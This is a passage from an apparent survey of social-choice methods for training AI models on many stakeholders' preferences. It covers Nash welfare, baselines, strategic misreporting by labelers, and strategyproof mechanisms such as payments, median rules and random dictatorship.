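*Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* (2015) derives the product from a different requirement, that a rule for dividing a good always give each of n people at least 1/n of the value they place on the whole good. Among rules that maximize a sum of w(u_i) for some curve w, the paper proves that a rule can meet this requirement only if u × w′(u) is the same at every u, so that a 1% gain counts equally however well off its recipient is. Only the logarithm has this property, and maximizing a sum of logarithms maximizes the product.

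### From bargaining to social welfare

John Nash proposed the product in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. As Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, the Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains u_i − d_i, where d_i is what party i gets if the talks fail. Nash proved that no other rule meets four conditions:

- No alternative agreement would make one party better off without making another worse off.
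- Parties in interchangeable positions get equal payoffs.
- Changing the unit or the zero of one party's payoffs doesn't change the agreement.
- If the parties would choose an agreement from a long list, they would also choose it from any shorter list that includes it, as long as the fallback stays the same.

The proof for two parties starts by rescaling payoffs so that the fallback is (0, 0) and the Nash solution is (1, 1), which the third condition allows. Every possible agreement then has payoffs that add up to at most 2, because otherwise some mixture of agreements would have a product above 1. We can then enlarge the problem to include every pair of payoffs that add up to at most 2, down to some lower limit. This larger problem treats the parties identically, so the first two conditions select (1, 1). The fourth condition then requires (1, 1) to be the choice in the original problem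 too.

Kıbrıs illustrates the third condition with the European Union and a candidate country negotiating a tariff t between 0 and 1. The candidate's payoff is t and the Union's is 1 − t, and both get zero if the talks fail. The Nash solution is a tariff of 0.5, and doubling the Union's payoffs doesn't change it. Under a rule that equalizes the two gains, the same doubling would raise the tariff from 0.5 to 0.67.

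In 1979, Kaneko and Nakamura turned the product into a welfare function, which ranks all of a society's options instead of selecting one agreement. They measured each person's gain relative to an option that is among the worst imaginable for everyone. Their example, which *Quantifying Inefficiency* quotes, is the death of every member of society.

Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, summarize the case for Nash welfare using three requirements for ranking options. An option that is better for someone and worse for nobody must rank higher. The ranking of two options must depend only on people's rewards from those two. The ranking may compare one person's gains with each other, but never with someone else's. Nash welfare, with optional weights for people who should count for more, is the only function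 that meets all three. Without a benchmark for measuring gains, no function does. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a related result for policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which only Nash welfare satisfies four axioms.

### Where the zero lies

The need for a benchmark gives Bob a new way to lie. Honest reports give him and Ann half of the behaviour each. Suppose he claims that 0.3 of the behaviour is his bare minimum, so that only what he gets above it counts as a gain. The objective becomes

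s_Ann × (s_Bob − 0.3),

which is highest when both factors are 0.35. His share rises from 0.50 to 0.65.

A person gains far more from the same claim in a large group. If 100 people all want different things, the claimant gets 0.3 plus a hundredth of the remaining 0.7, or 30.7% of the behaviour instead of 1%. If everyone claims 0.3, no policy can meet all the claims, so there is no product of positive gains to maximize.

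In a negotiation, the fallback is a fact about the world, because either party can walk away and bring it about. Stakeholders in AI training have no such power, and comparison data don't fix a zero for their rewards. The developer therefore has to choose a baseline. If Ann's and Bob's rewards there are d_Ann and d_Bob, and each gets a reward of 1 per unit of behaviour, his share is

s_Bob = (1 + d_Bob − d_Ann) / 2.

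| Baseline | Ann's reward there | Bob's reward there | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer written for the other person | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A reference model that writes for Ann 60% of the time, for Bob 20% and for nobody 20% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| A refusal, which Bob minds less than Ann does | 0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| The worst possible answer, which offends only Bob | 0 | −0.6 | 0.20 |

With the reference model as the baseline, we can learn from comparisons how much more someone likes the new policy than the old one, because any constant added to their rewards cancels. If the reference model is already accurate, Bob also gains nothing from his earlier lie that accuracy is worth nothing to him, because it lowers his reward and his baseline equally. But the baseline preserves whatever advantage the reference model gave Ann. If that model already wrote for her 90% of the time and for Bob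 the other 10%, no policy could improve on it for both of them, so training could make no progress.

A refusal is an easy baseline to define, since a model can refuse almost any request, but it favours people who are content with refusals, such as someone who mainly wants the model to avoid risky topics. Using the worst answer as the baseline is closest to what Kaneko and Nakamura had in mind, but it gives Bob the smallest share because he has the most to fear from that answer. This baseline also depends on which answers the developer considers, so adding an option that nobody wants can change the winner, as it did under range normalization.

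*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* measures each person's welfare relative to a random choice between two answers. This baseline works for the paper's weighted sums. Under Nash welfare, it would fail whenever two people disagree about a single pair of answers, because any policy better than the random choice for one of them would be worse for the other.

Researchers who apply Nash bargaining to several training objectives rather than several people also disagree about the baseline. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes a method for training one model on many tasks, with the model's unchanged parameters as the baseline. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) first finds an equilibrium of the competition between objectives, then measures improvements from there.

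People can manipulate a baseline that is calculated from their own reports. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (Aziz and Brown, 2020) studies a lottery that gives five people one item each, with random assignment as the baseline. Two people like only the first item and two others like only the second. If everyone is honest, each person in the first pair gets the first item with probability 1/2. One of them can raise this to 11/20 by claiming to like the second item too. Random assignment then appears to give that person a 2/5 chance of a liked item instead of 1/5, so the Nash solution has to offer them more before they seem to gain. A chatbot user could similarly pretend to enjoy what the reference model already does.

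### Lies about the middle of the scale

Even with an agreed zero, Bob can misreport how intermediate outcomes compare with his best one. Suppose a model can write in any style between Ann's and Bob's. If the style is a fraction x of the way towards hers, her reward is x and his is √(1 − x), so he gets 0.71 from a style halfway between them. Under honest reports, the model maximizes

x × √(1 − x),

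which gives x = 2/3 and leaves Bob with a reward of 0.58. If he instead reports 1 − x, the halfway style looks worth only 0.5 to him. The model then chooses x = 1/2, and his true reward rises to 0.71. Range normalization would not correct this report either.

In bargaining theory, the shape of this curve represents attitudes to risk. Someone with Bob's true curve would rather have the halfway style for certain than toss a coin between the two extremes. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a party does better when the other party is more risk-averse. In the same square-root example, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) finds that the risk-neutral party gets 0.618 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, compared with 0.667 under the Nash solution.

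People therefore gain by acting less risk-averse than they are. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that under the Nash solution each party does best by reporting the least risk aversion the rules allow, whatever the other party does. If two people are dividing a single good and neither may claim to enjoy risk, both report utility that is linear in their share, and each gets half.

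If Bob claimed that the halfway style was worth less than 0.5, the model would do better by alternating between the two extremes. His average reward would then be 0.5, which is less than he gets by being honest. This limit on lying exists only if the model can alternate. When it has to settle on a single answer, a person can gain by understating the value of a compromise all the way down to zero.

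With several goods, people can also misreport which ones they prefer, and no single lie is always best. Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) studies this case for two people under a class of bargaining solutions that includes Nash's. When each person's lie is the best response to the other's, the possible results include the outcomes of a market with equal incomes. Sobel later found much the same for relative utilitarianism.

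Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extends this to larger groups and to public goods, which everyone consumes together, as users share a model. In the favourable outcomes, each person has their own price for the public good, which reflects how much they value it, and at those prices everyone wants the same amount. Users don't buy a model's behaviour this way, so the result gives a developer little reassurance. Kıbrıs also gives two-person examples in which, even with prices, lying leads to a worse outcome that neither person can escape by changing only their own report.

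### The same ranking, a different result

People can manipulate Nash welfare without changing the order of their preferences. Aziz and Brown prove this with five people who share five divisible items. The first person values item 1 at 10 and the other four items at 1 each. Under honest reports, she gets all of item 1 and nothing else. If she claims the other items are worth 8 each, she keeps item 1 and also gets three eighths of an item, which raises her true reward from 10 to about 10.4.

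The lie works because Nash welfare gives each extra bit of an item to the person whose reward it raises by the largest percentage. When she is honest, another whole item would raise her reward by 10%. Her lie makes that increase look like 80%, compared with about 55% for the people who would otherwise receive those items. She benefits from overstating the value of her less preferred options, whereas Bob benefited from understating the value of a compromise, so a developer can't correct for manipulation by adjusting everyone's middle scores in one direction.

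If people can only say whether they like each item, neither individuals nor groups can gain by lying when Nash welfare divides the items between them. Simpler feedback can remove a weakness that arises when people report how strongly they like each item. This protection applies to goods that people receive separately, but when they share decisions, they can still gain by free-riding under Nash welfare, even with simple approvals.

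### One low score among many high ones

A product is very sensitive to rewards near zero, which gives each person something close to a veto. Suppose answer A is worth 1 to nine people and 0.001 to a tenth, while answer B is worth 0.5 to the nine and 1 to the tenth. The products are 0.001 for A and about 0.002 for B, so B wins even though nine people lose half their reward. If the tenth person's reward for A were exactly zero, A would lose no matter how many people loved it. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) notes that a single zero makes the sum of logarithms minus infinity.

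Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022), in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, simulated what a dishonest voter can do with this power. They compared 15 voting rules on nine kinds of electorate, usually with ten voters, and generated 10,000 elections for each setting. In each election, one voter knew how everyone else had voted and cast the vote that benefited them most. The Nash rule scored candidates by the logarithm of their position on each ballot, and no number of first places could make up for its penalty for a last place.

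When everyone was honest, the Nash rule did well on average, minimum and Nash welfare, but it was among the rules that lost the most when one voter lied. In most of the electorates, some other rule then produced higher Nash welfare, even though the Nash rule is designed to maximize it. The exceptions included elections with fewer than about 40 candidates and completely random preferences. With ballots modelled on figure-skating judges' scores, one liar among 100 voters could still block nearly everyone's preferred candidate by ranking that candidate last.

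These results exaggerate the danger for a developer who has better information than rankings. The huge penalty for last place was a workaround for log 0, and someone who ranks an answer last may still find it quite good. The simulated liar also knew exactly how everyone else had voted. But a stakeholder who rates answers directly can still veto one in the same way by scoring it near zero.

Adding 0.1 to every reward would weaken the veto, and A would win the ten-person example by a wide margin. However, the constant makes Nash welfare sensitive to scale again, so people would gain by overstating their conversion rates. A constant proportional to each person's best reward avoids this, but people can then lie about how their best reward compares with their other rewards.

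Near-zero rewards also make Nash welfare hard to estimate. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) approximates it from summary statistics of a population's preferences, with an error bound that grows with the ratio between the highest and lowest possible rewards. With ten levels of these statistics, the bound on the error in the average log reward is about 0.0000015 for a ratio of 4. For a ratio of 10,000, it is 7.4, which is too large to be useful.

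### Withholding part of each person's share

Some mechanisms make honesty the best strategy by giving people less than their Nash-optimal share. The best known is the Partial Allocation mechanism, which Cole and colleagues proposed in 2013. It first finds the division that maximizes the product. Bob then keeps only a fraction of what that division gives him:

(product of the others' rewards with Bob present) / (product of the others' rewards if he were absent).

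The mechanism discards the rest. Bob's final reward is his original reward times this fraction. This equals the product of everyone's rewards divided by a number that his report can't affect, so he does best when the mechanism maximizes the true product, which it does if he reports honestly. Withholding part of his reward gives him a reason to be honest, as a payment does in an auction.

This wastes some of the model's behaviour. Ann would have all of the behaviour if Bob were absent and has half with him present, so Bob keeps only half of his half. The same holds for Ann, so half of the model's behaviour benefits nobody. With 100 people who want different things, each keeps 37% of their 1%. This is close to the worst case, because *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016) reports that everyone is guaranteed at least 1/2.718 of their original value, or about 37%. When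 there are only two divisible items, *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency* (2012) gives a truthful mechanism that leaves each of n people at least n/(n + 1) of their original value, which is 67% for two people and 99% for a hundred.

Some loss is hard to avoid. Elokda and colleagues cite a 1980 theorem by Hylland about rules for choosing among three or more options when people may have any rewards at all. If nobody can gain by lying and the rule never picks an option that is worse than another for someone and better for nobody, the rule must amount to drawing a person at random and doing what they want.

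A single shared model could withhold behaviour only crudely. The developer could replace some of Bob's answers with useless ones if each answer suits just one person, but worsening an answer that pleases both Ann and Bob would penalise her too. The developer could instead limit Bob's usage or give him a weaker model. But a developer who can treat users separately can usually give each one a separate policy, which removes most of the conflict that made lying worthwhile. Withholding makes more sense for things that users compete for, such as computing time. Withholding also can't discipline hired annotators, who may never use the model they help to train.

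### Nash welfare in current training methods

*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on the square root of the product of user welfare and model welfare. User welfare combined the quality of an answer with its length and the time its reasoning took. Model welfare combined quality and length with how well the model followed a required reasoning format, in which it writes out the payoffs of possible replies before choosing one. Both "parties" were scores that the designers had defined, so nobody could lie about them.

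On four test sets, the method raised the square-root measure by an average of 7.2% over the baselines. It scored higher on this measure than a model trained on an equally weighted sum on all four sets, for example 0.500 to 0.426 on mathematics, but its plain sum was also higher on all four. A model fully optimized for the sum should not have the lower sum, so at least part of the improvement probably came from more effective training rather than a fairer trade-off. Three annotators rated the method's answers 4.15 out of 5 on average, against 3.73 for a version trained only to imitate example answers, but they didn't rate the model trained on the sum.

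GTAlign also shows that a product of payoffs can be sensitive to changes other than scale. Doubling all the user's payoffs would leave the best reply unchanged. Subtracting a charge for each word the model writes, as a provider might for customers who pay by length, switched the model from asking a clarifying question to answering directly. Zhu and colleagues warn that a provider could use such edits to manipulate the model.

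*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) tests a Nash method that weights the objectives at each training step so that weight times progress is the same for each. If someone multiplies one objective by 10, its weight falls to a tenth and the step doesn't change. The implementation sets a minimum and a maximum weight to keep training stable, so this invariance ends once a weight reaches either limit.

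Both methods balance qualities of an answer, whereas Zhong and colleagues use Nash welfare as their main rule for combining different parties' rewards. They find that as data accumulate, the error in their method shrinks at the same rate under Nash, utilitarian and max-min welfare. So the difficulty of learning rewards is no reason to prefer one of the three, at least when everybody answers honestly.

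### Comparing people with themselves over time

Elokda and colleagues make the most direct argument that scale invariance defends against lying. If a system gives priority to whoever reports the greatest urgency, everyone has a reason to exaggerate, so a system that elicits truthful reports has to ignore their scale. Elokda and colleagues admit that this often makes Nash welfare useless for a single decision. If two drivers want the last place in a fast lane and differ only in the scale of their urgency, Nash welfare can do no better than a coin toss.

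When decisions repeat, a person's urgency today can be compared with their urgency on other days. If someone who is rarely in a hurry is in one today, they should get priority over someone who is always in a hurry. In a karma economy, drivers bid for the fast lane with tokens that they can't buy or sell, and the system then shares the tokens that winners spend among all drivers. A driver who claimed to be in a hurry every day would soon run out of tokens. Elokda and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting equilibrium maximizes long-run Nash welfare.

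A chatbot's users also make many requests, so a developer could in principle do the same for them. Like rescaling each person's rewards across all prompts together, this would preserve differences between one user's requests but not lasting differences between users. The method still needs a baseline. For the fast lane, Elokda and colleagues suggest a highway with no priority lanes, which drivers already know from experience.

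## Training rules that discourage misreporting

People can still gain by lying after a developer rescales their rewards or switches to Nash welfare. The developer could instead look for a training rule that makes honesty the best strategy, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem limits what such a rule can achieve. The theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, covers voting rules that involve no chance and can select any of three or more options. If such a rule is strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting, it must be a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets their favourite. Gibbard also showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over rules that each depend on only one voter's report or choose between two fixed options.

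*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these results to AI training by treating each possible answer as a candidate. A strategyproof training method then amounts to a strategyproof voting rule, so it has the same limits. The paper proves that with k labelers, no such method can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest possible total reward, however much data it has.

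Suppose one of 100 labelers is the dictator. Answer A is worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to anyone else, while answer B is worth 0.99 to the dictator and 1 to everyone else. The dictatorship picks A, which has a total value of about 1, even though B has a total value of almost 100.

Drawing the dictator at random doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each labeler has a personal favourite worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and everyone would get 0.99 from a compromise answer. A random dictator never picks the compromise, so the total is again about 1. Lowering p makes no difference in this example. The compromise has a power mean of 0.99 at every p because everyone gets the same amount, while the random draw gives each person about 0.01 on average.

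These are worst cases, in which people may have any preferences. A developer can do better by assuming more about people's preferences, charging money, or tolerating a small incentive to lie.

### How a labeler can fool max-min training

To prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, Kleine Buening and colleagues use two labelers and two answers. Suppose that answers differ in detail and warmth. Ann cares only about detail, and Bob cares equally about both. Answer A has a moderate amount of each, while answer B has more detail and no warmth. Their rewards are:

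| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ann, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.375 |

If Ann and Bob are both honest, max-min picks answer A, where the lowest reward is 0.5. If Ann pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, A appears to be worth nothing to her and max-min picks B. Her true reward rises to 0.75 and Bob's falls to 0.375. If the model can alternate between the answers, it responds to her lie by giving B four times out of seven, and Ann gets 0.64 on average, which is more than if she were honest.

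The same lie also works when the rewards are simply added up. If Bob cared only about warmth, A would have a total of 1 and B 0.75. Ann's pretended dislike lowers A's apparent total to 0.5, so B wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this example to show that people can also manipulate the cautious method of Zhong and colleagues when it maximizes total reward.

A single liar can destroy almost all of the total reward. Suppose 99 honest labelers each get 0.01 from answer A and nothing from B, and the last labeler gets 0.001 from B. If the rule accepts reports of up to 1, that labeler can claim a reward of 1 for B and make B win. The liar gains 0.001, while the others lose 0.99 between them. This works only because the honest rewards are far below the maximum. If the developer first rescaled everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1, the 99 would easily outvote the liar.

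### Charging groups for the harm they do to others

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a provider that trains one model for several paying groups, such as hospitals or company departments. Each group reports its rewards and its number of members. The provider then maximizes the sum of the groups' average rewards, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

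Rescaling rewards does not stop these groups from misreporting them. Sun and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and rescale each group's rewards so that either their total or their maximum is 1. Unless a group is indifferent between all the answers, it still gains by understating its reward for its least favourite answer if that reward is above zero. This holds whatever the other groups report, as long as the trained model gives every answer some probability. If a group's lowest reward is already zero, it cannot tell this lie, but Sun and colleagues show that some other lie will usually benefit it.

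Suppose answer X is worth 1 to Ann and 0.5 to Bob, and answer Y is worth 0.5 to Ann and 1 to Bob. The reference model gives both answers equally often, and β is 1. The table shows what happens if Ann reports her true value for Y and if she reports 0 instead.

| Ann's report for Y | Probability of X | Ann's true reward | Ann's payment | Reward minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the truth) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
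| 0 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Ann's payment equals the loss her participation causes everyone else. If the provider trained the model for Bob alone, his reward minus the penalty would be 0.78. When Ann is honest, he gets 0.75 and there is no penalty, so she pays 0.03. When she lies, his reward minus the penalty is only 0.66, so she pays 0.12. The lie raises her reward by 0.06 but her payment by 0.09.

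Honest reporting is in general each group's best strategy, for much the same reason as under the Partial Allocation mechanism. Each group's reward minus its payment equals the true training objective minus a number the group can't affect, so each group wants the provider to maximize the true objective.

The payments also remove the incentive to exaggerate a group's size, and an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it. For common penalties, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, any other payment rule that makes honesty the best strategy differs from this one only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect. If the provider never pays groups to take part, it can't charge less than this formula does. If measurement errors leave every recorded reward within ε of the reported one, a group can gain at most 2ε per member by lying.

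Calculating the payments exactly requires an extra training run for each group, to find out how the other groups would have fared without it. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can compare the final model with versions saved during the main run, but this weakens the guarantee of honest reporting. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which preserves the incentive to report honestly but can make some payments negative.

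Experiments tested the payments on Llama-2 7B in two tasks. In the first, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. In the second, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted high-quality ones. To save computation, the provider chose from a fixed set of blends of models that had each been trained on one reward. A group could overstate its size or exaggerate how much its rewards differed from the other group's. Both lies increased the liar's reward, but once payments were counted, honesty was best in every setting. The theory already predicts this, so the more informative finding is that such simple lies benefit a group with a real language model when it isn't charged for them. The groups were simulated, so the tests don't show how real customers would behave.

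These payments treat a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. If a dollar matters only a tenth as much to Ann as to Bob, she does best by claiming that her group is ten times its real size and paying the higher charge. The model is then optimized for willingness to pay instead of satisfaction. Like withholding, payments are a poor fit for hired annotators.

### Taking the median of people's preferences

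Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a defence that needs no payments. They assume each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as detail and warmth. The method estimates each labeler's weights from that labeler's comparisons, then takes the median across labelers for each feature. To allow for uncertainty, it chooses the policy whose worst-case reward is highest across the medians consistent with the data.

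Suppose five labelers weight warmth at −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1, so using either one rewards warmth. If the second labeler reports −100 instead of −1, the average falls to −19.2, but the median is still 1. That labeler could change the median only by reporting a weight above 1, which would not help someone who dislikes warmth.

This argument works only if the model can vary each feature independently, so that just the sign of each median matters. Real features often conflict, as detail and brevity do. Suppose the model must choose between those two. Ann values detail at 0.7 and brevity at 0.6, a second labeler values them at 0.55 and 0.3, and a third at 0.4 and 0.8. The medians are 0.55 for detail and 0.6 for brevity, so brevity wins. If Ann instead reports a value of 0 for brevity, its median falls to 0.3 and detail, which she prefers, wins.

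Even when the features are independent, the rule is exactly strategyproof only if the developer knows everyone's reported weights precisely. With n comparisons per labeler and d features, the most a labeler can gain by lying is roughly proportional to

√(d/n).

Quadrupling the comparisons therefore halves the limit. The limit also depends on how well each labeler's comparisons cover every policy training might produce, because a lie could lead training to any of them. Some labelers may still exaggerate the size of their weights, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this doesn't worsen the welfare guarantee as long as the weights have the right signs.

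That guarantee says that with k labelers, average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage. The second term is estimation error. If the number of labelers doubles, each of them must supply four times as many comparisons to keep it from growing.

The first term relies on the median approaching the average as more labelers join. This happens when people's weights are spread evenly around the average, but not when they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of labelers weight warmth at −0.1 and 40% weight it at 1. The average is 0.34, but the median stays at −0.1 however many labelers there are. The median rule therefore makes the model as cold as possible to satisfy a majority with a mild preference, although the minority loses far more than the majority gains. The paper is purely theoretical, so there is no evidence yet of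 how often real preferences are lopsided in this way.

### Counting only which answer people prefer

Another way to stop exaggeration is to ignore how strongly people prefer an answer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* considers rules under which everyone votes for one of two candidate answers to each prompt, and extra votes for an answer never make it less likely. The paper proves that every such rule is strategyproof if people's rewards are linear in an answer's features. A vote affects only its own prompt, so nobody can gain on other prompts by voting for the answer they like less.

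Majority voting and random dictatorship, which follows a randomly drawn person on each prompt, both discourage misreporting. Pooled training has the same effect on average welfare as random dictatorship when everyone always picks the answer they prefer, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each person.

Ignoring how strongly people prefer an answer can greatly reduce the group's total welfare. Suppose 90 people prefer answer A by 0.1 each and ten prefer answer B by 2 each. B is better by 11 in total, but random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen person's preference, picks A 90% of the time. On average, this is worse for the group than a coin toss. The paper proves that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare in the worst case, but loses little when people's preferences are similar.

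The paper then used real choices about kidney allocation, food donation, chatbot answers and trolley problems to estimate the loss. Random dictatorship lost a limited fraction of the best possible total welfare, and it lost less where majorities were larger. When choices were almost free of noise, it also gave the most equal welfare across people. But some of the people who judged chatbot answers did worse under random dictatorship than under a coin toss, as some also did under the utilitarian objective and ordinary pooled training.

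These results depend on how well the fitted preferences describe people. The preferences correctly predicted about 88% of the choices left out of the fitting for kidneys, 80% for food donation and 75% for chatbot answers. For trolley problems they predicted only 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the welfare estimates there are weak evidence. The food donation data also came from just 19 people. The calculations treated everyone's choices as honest, so they measure the welfare lost by requiring strategyproofness but not how much lying it prevents.

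### Adjusting influence as answers prove right or wrong

When a developer collects feedback repeatedly, it can weight each person's next report by their past accuracy. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies this on platforms like navigation apps. For a question such as whether a route is congested, workers report how likely it is that one of two answers is correct. The platform trains on a weighted average of their reports. It later checks the answers against other data, such as road sensor measurements, and adjusts each worker's weight according to their accuracy. A worker who exaggerates to sway the current result therefore risks losing influence over later ones.

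Hao and Duan prove that honesty is the best strategy for workers who want long-term influence or pay. The platform's regret, meaning its total shortfall compared with following the most accurate worker, grows at most with the square root of the number of rounds, so the limit on the average shortfall per round falls toward zero. Under a median rule, the average shortfall doesn't vanish even if everyone is honest, because the median never gives full credit to the most accurate worker. Hao and Duan obtain the same square-root rate when only one worker gives feedback in each round.

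The scheme requires a correct answer that the platform can eventually check, so it suits disputes about facts rather than about what people want. If a developer treated the majority's choice as the correct answer, Eve would steadily lose influence, much as she would under a method that scores people's trustworthiness.

### What survives below p = 1

Payments work because the utilitarian objective is a sum, so a charge can represent the harm done to everyone else. Sun and colleagues note that their method doesn't extend to Nash welfare or MaxMin-RLHF. The running example shows that when p is negative, no other payments can make people honest about their conversion rates either.

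Suppose Ann's rate is 1. Under max-min, Bob gets 0.80 of the behaviour if he reports a rate of 0.25 and 0.50 if he reports 1. If his true rate is 1, the extra 0.30 is worth 0.30 to him, so he will understate his rate unless the larger share costs at least 0.30 more. If his true rate is 0.25, the extra behaviour is worth only 0.075 to him, so he will overstate his rate if the larger share costs 0.30 more. No difference in price can therefore make him report honestly in both cases.

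The same conflict arises at every p below 0, because reporting a lower rate always brings a larger share. It disappears when p is between 0 and 1. At p = 0.5, Bob gets 0.50 of the behaviour by reporting 1 and 0.20 by reporting 0.25. Any extra charge between 0.075 and 0.30 for the larger share makes him report honestly, whether his true rate is 1 or 0.25. At p = 0, his reported rate doesn't affect his share, so no charge is needed, although he can still misreport in other ways.

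Median rules and directional votes don't maximize a power mean, so a developer who adopts one can no longer choose p. A median or majority rule gives Eve nothing, although max-min would give her half of the behaviour. These rules therefore discourage lying by overriding the kind of minority that a low p is supposed to protect.

Random dictatorship is better for her because it gives her 1% of the behaviour, the same as Nash welfare does. More generally, whenever each answer benefits only one side, it divides the behaviour exactly as Nash welfare would, and nobody can gain by misreporting. The two rules differ when a good compromise exists. If an answer gives both Ann and Bob 85% of what they want, Nash welfare always chooses it, but random dictatorship never does, and each gets only 50% on average.

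### A guaranteed minimum instead of a low p

A developer who wants to protect the worst-off could keep the sum as the objective and add one of the welfare floors from *Algorithmic Impact*. The simplest requires that nobody be worse off than under a coin toss between two answers. A looser one allows each person to lose, relative to the coin toss, up to a fraction ε of the most they could have gained. Both floors can always be met, because a coin toss satisfies them for everyone.

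With such a floor, Dan, whom no policy can please, doesn't prevent the model from improving for other people. His welfare is zero under every policy, so he always meets the floor.

A floor also lets the developer limit in advance what Carol can cost everyone else. Her conversion rate is 0.01, and suppose she disagrees with the other 99 people about every prompt. Max-min gives her 99% of the behaviour. With a floor, her share is

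(1 − ε) / 2,

which is 50% at ε = 0, 25% at ε = 0.5 and 5% at ε = 0.9. At ε = 0 she can still reduce everyone to a coin toss, however little she cares. The formula doesn't contain her conversion rate, so Eve would get the same share in her place, although she has a hundred times as much at stake.

The paper's "public spirit" constraint can separate the two cases. It accepts a person's loss relative to the coin toss if

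(1 − γ) × (their loss) ≤ γ × (average gain per person),

where γ is between 0 and 1. For any γ from about 0.01 to 0.5, this lets the majority override Carol, whose loss is tiny, but still guarantees Eve a coin toss. The distinction depends on the size of their recorded rewards, however, so Carol could obtain Eve's protection by exaggerating hers.

People can also manipulate a simple floor by hiding their satisfaction, as they can under max-min. Suppose half the prompts concern accuracy, where Eve agrees with everyone else, and half concern tone, where she disagrees. She cares equally about both, while the others care more about accuracy. If the majority decides everything, her gain on accuracy cancels her loss on tone, which puts her at a floor of zero. If she pretends not to care about accuracy, she appears to be below the floor, and the developer has to settle questions of tone by coin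 toss. If she pretends to oppose the majority on accuracy as strongly as on tone, the developer can meet the floor with the least loss to the others by letting her decide the tone every time.

Payments would not restore honesty here, because Eve's report changes which policies the developer may choose. Sun and colleagues' argument still holds if the developer restricts the choice of policies without using anyone's report. For example, the developer could reserve 0.5% of the model's behaviour for each of 100 stakeholders, then divide the other half to maximize the sum of reported rewards and charge each stakeholder for the harm their report does to others. Nobody could enlarge their reserved share by appearing dissatisfied. But a reserved share doesn't guarantee any particular level of satisfaction, and Carol would get a reward of only 0.00005 from hers.

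## Resources, capabilities and envy-freeness in place of satisfaction

Normalization, Nash welfare and payments are all attempts to correct the rewards people report. Some philosophers and economists would stop using satisfaction as the measure. If it can be extreme, mismeasured or faked, they would equalize something else, such as the resources people receive or what people can do with them. A developer who followed this advice wouldn't need to know whether Bob's conversion rate of 0.25 is a trait, an error or a lie, as long as the new measure doesn't depend on it.

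### Dworkin's auction and insurance

Rawls's primary goods are one such measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2002) describes another, from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who values a resource by what other people would give up to have it. In his auction, everyone starts with the same purchasing power and bids for all the available goods until nobody wants to change their bids. People may end up with very different bundles, but each could have bought anyone else's, so nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own.

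Suppose Ann and Bob each have 100 tokens to bid for control over these prompts. Ann again cares ten times as much about medical answers, so she spends all her tokens on the medical prompts. Bob cares ten times as much about style, so he spends his on style. Multiplying all of Bob's rewards by 10 or by 0.25 changes nothing, because he still has 100 tokens and the same reasons for spending them. Among 100 bidders who all want different things, the utility monster and Carol each get 1% of the behaviour. Dan, who can't be pleased, can waste at most 1%.

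Like Nash welfare, the auction is unaffected by the scale of people's rewards, and the two give the same division when rewards add up across goods. Under both, bidders can gain by misrepresenting which goods they want. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) cites a result that lying can at most double a bidder's utility in markets of this kind.

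People also differ in health and talent, which an auction can't redistribute. Dworkin counts these as resources and asks how much insurance people with equal money would buy against disability or low earning power if they didn't know their own risk. He argues that taxes and transfers should roughly match what that insurance would pay out. The aim is to compensate people for bad luck they couldn't avoid, but not for gambles they chose or for expensive tastes, which the next section discusses.

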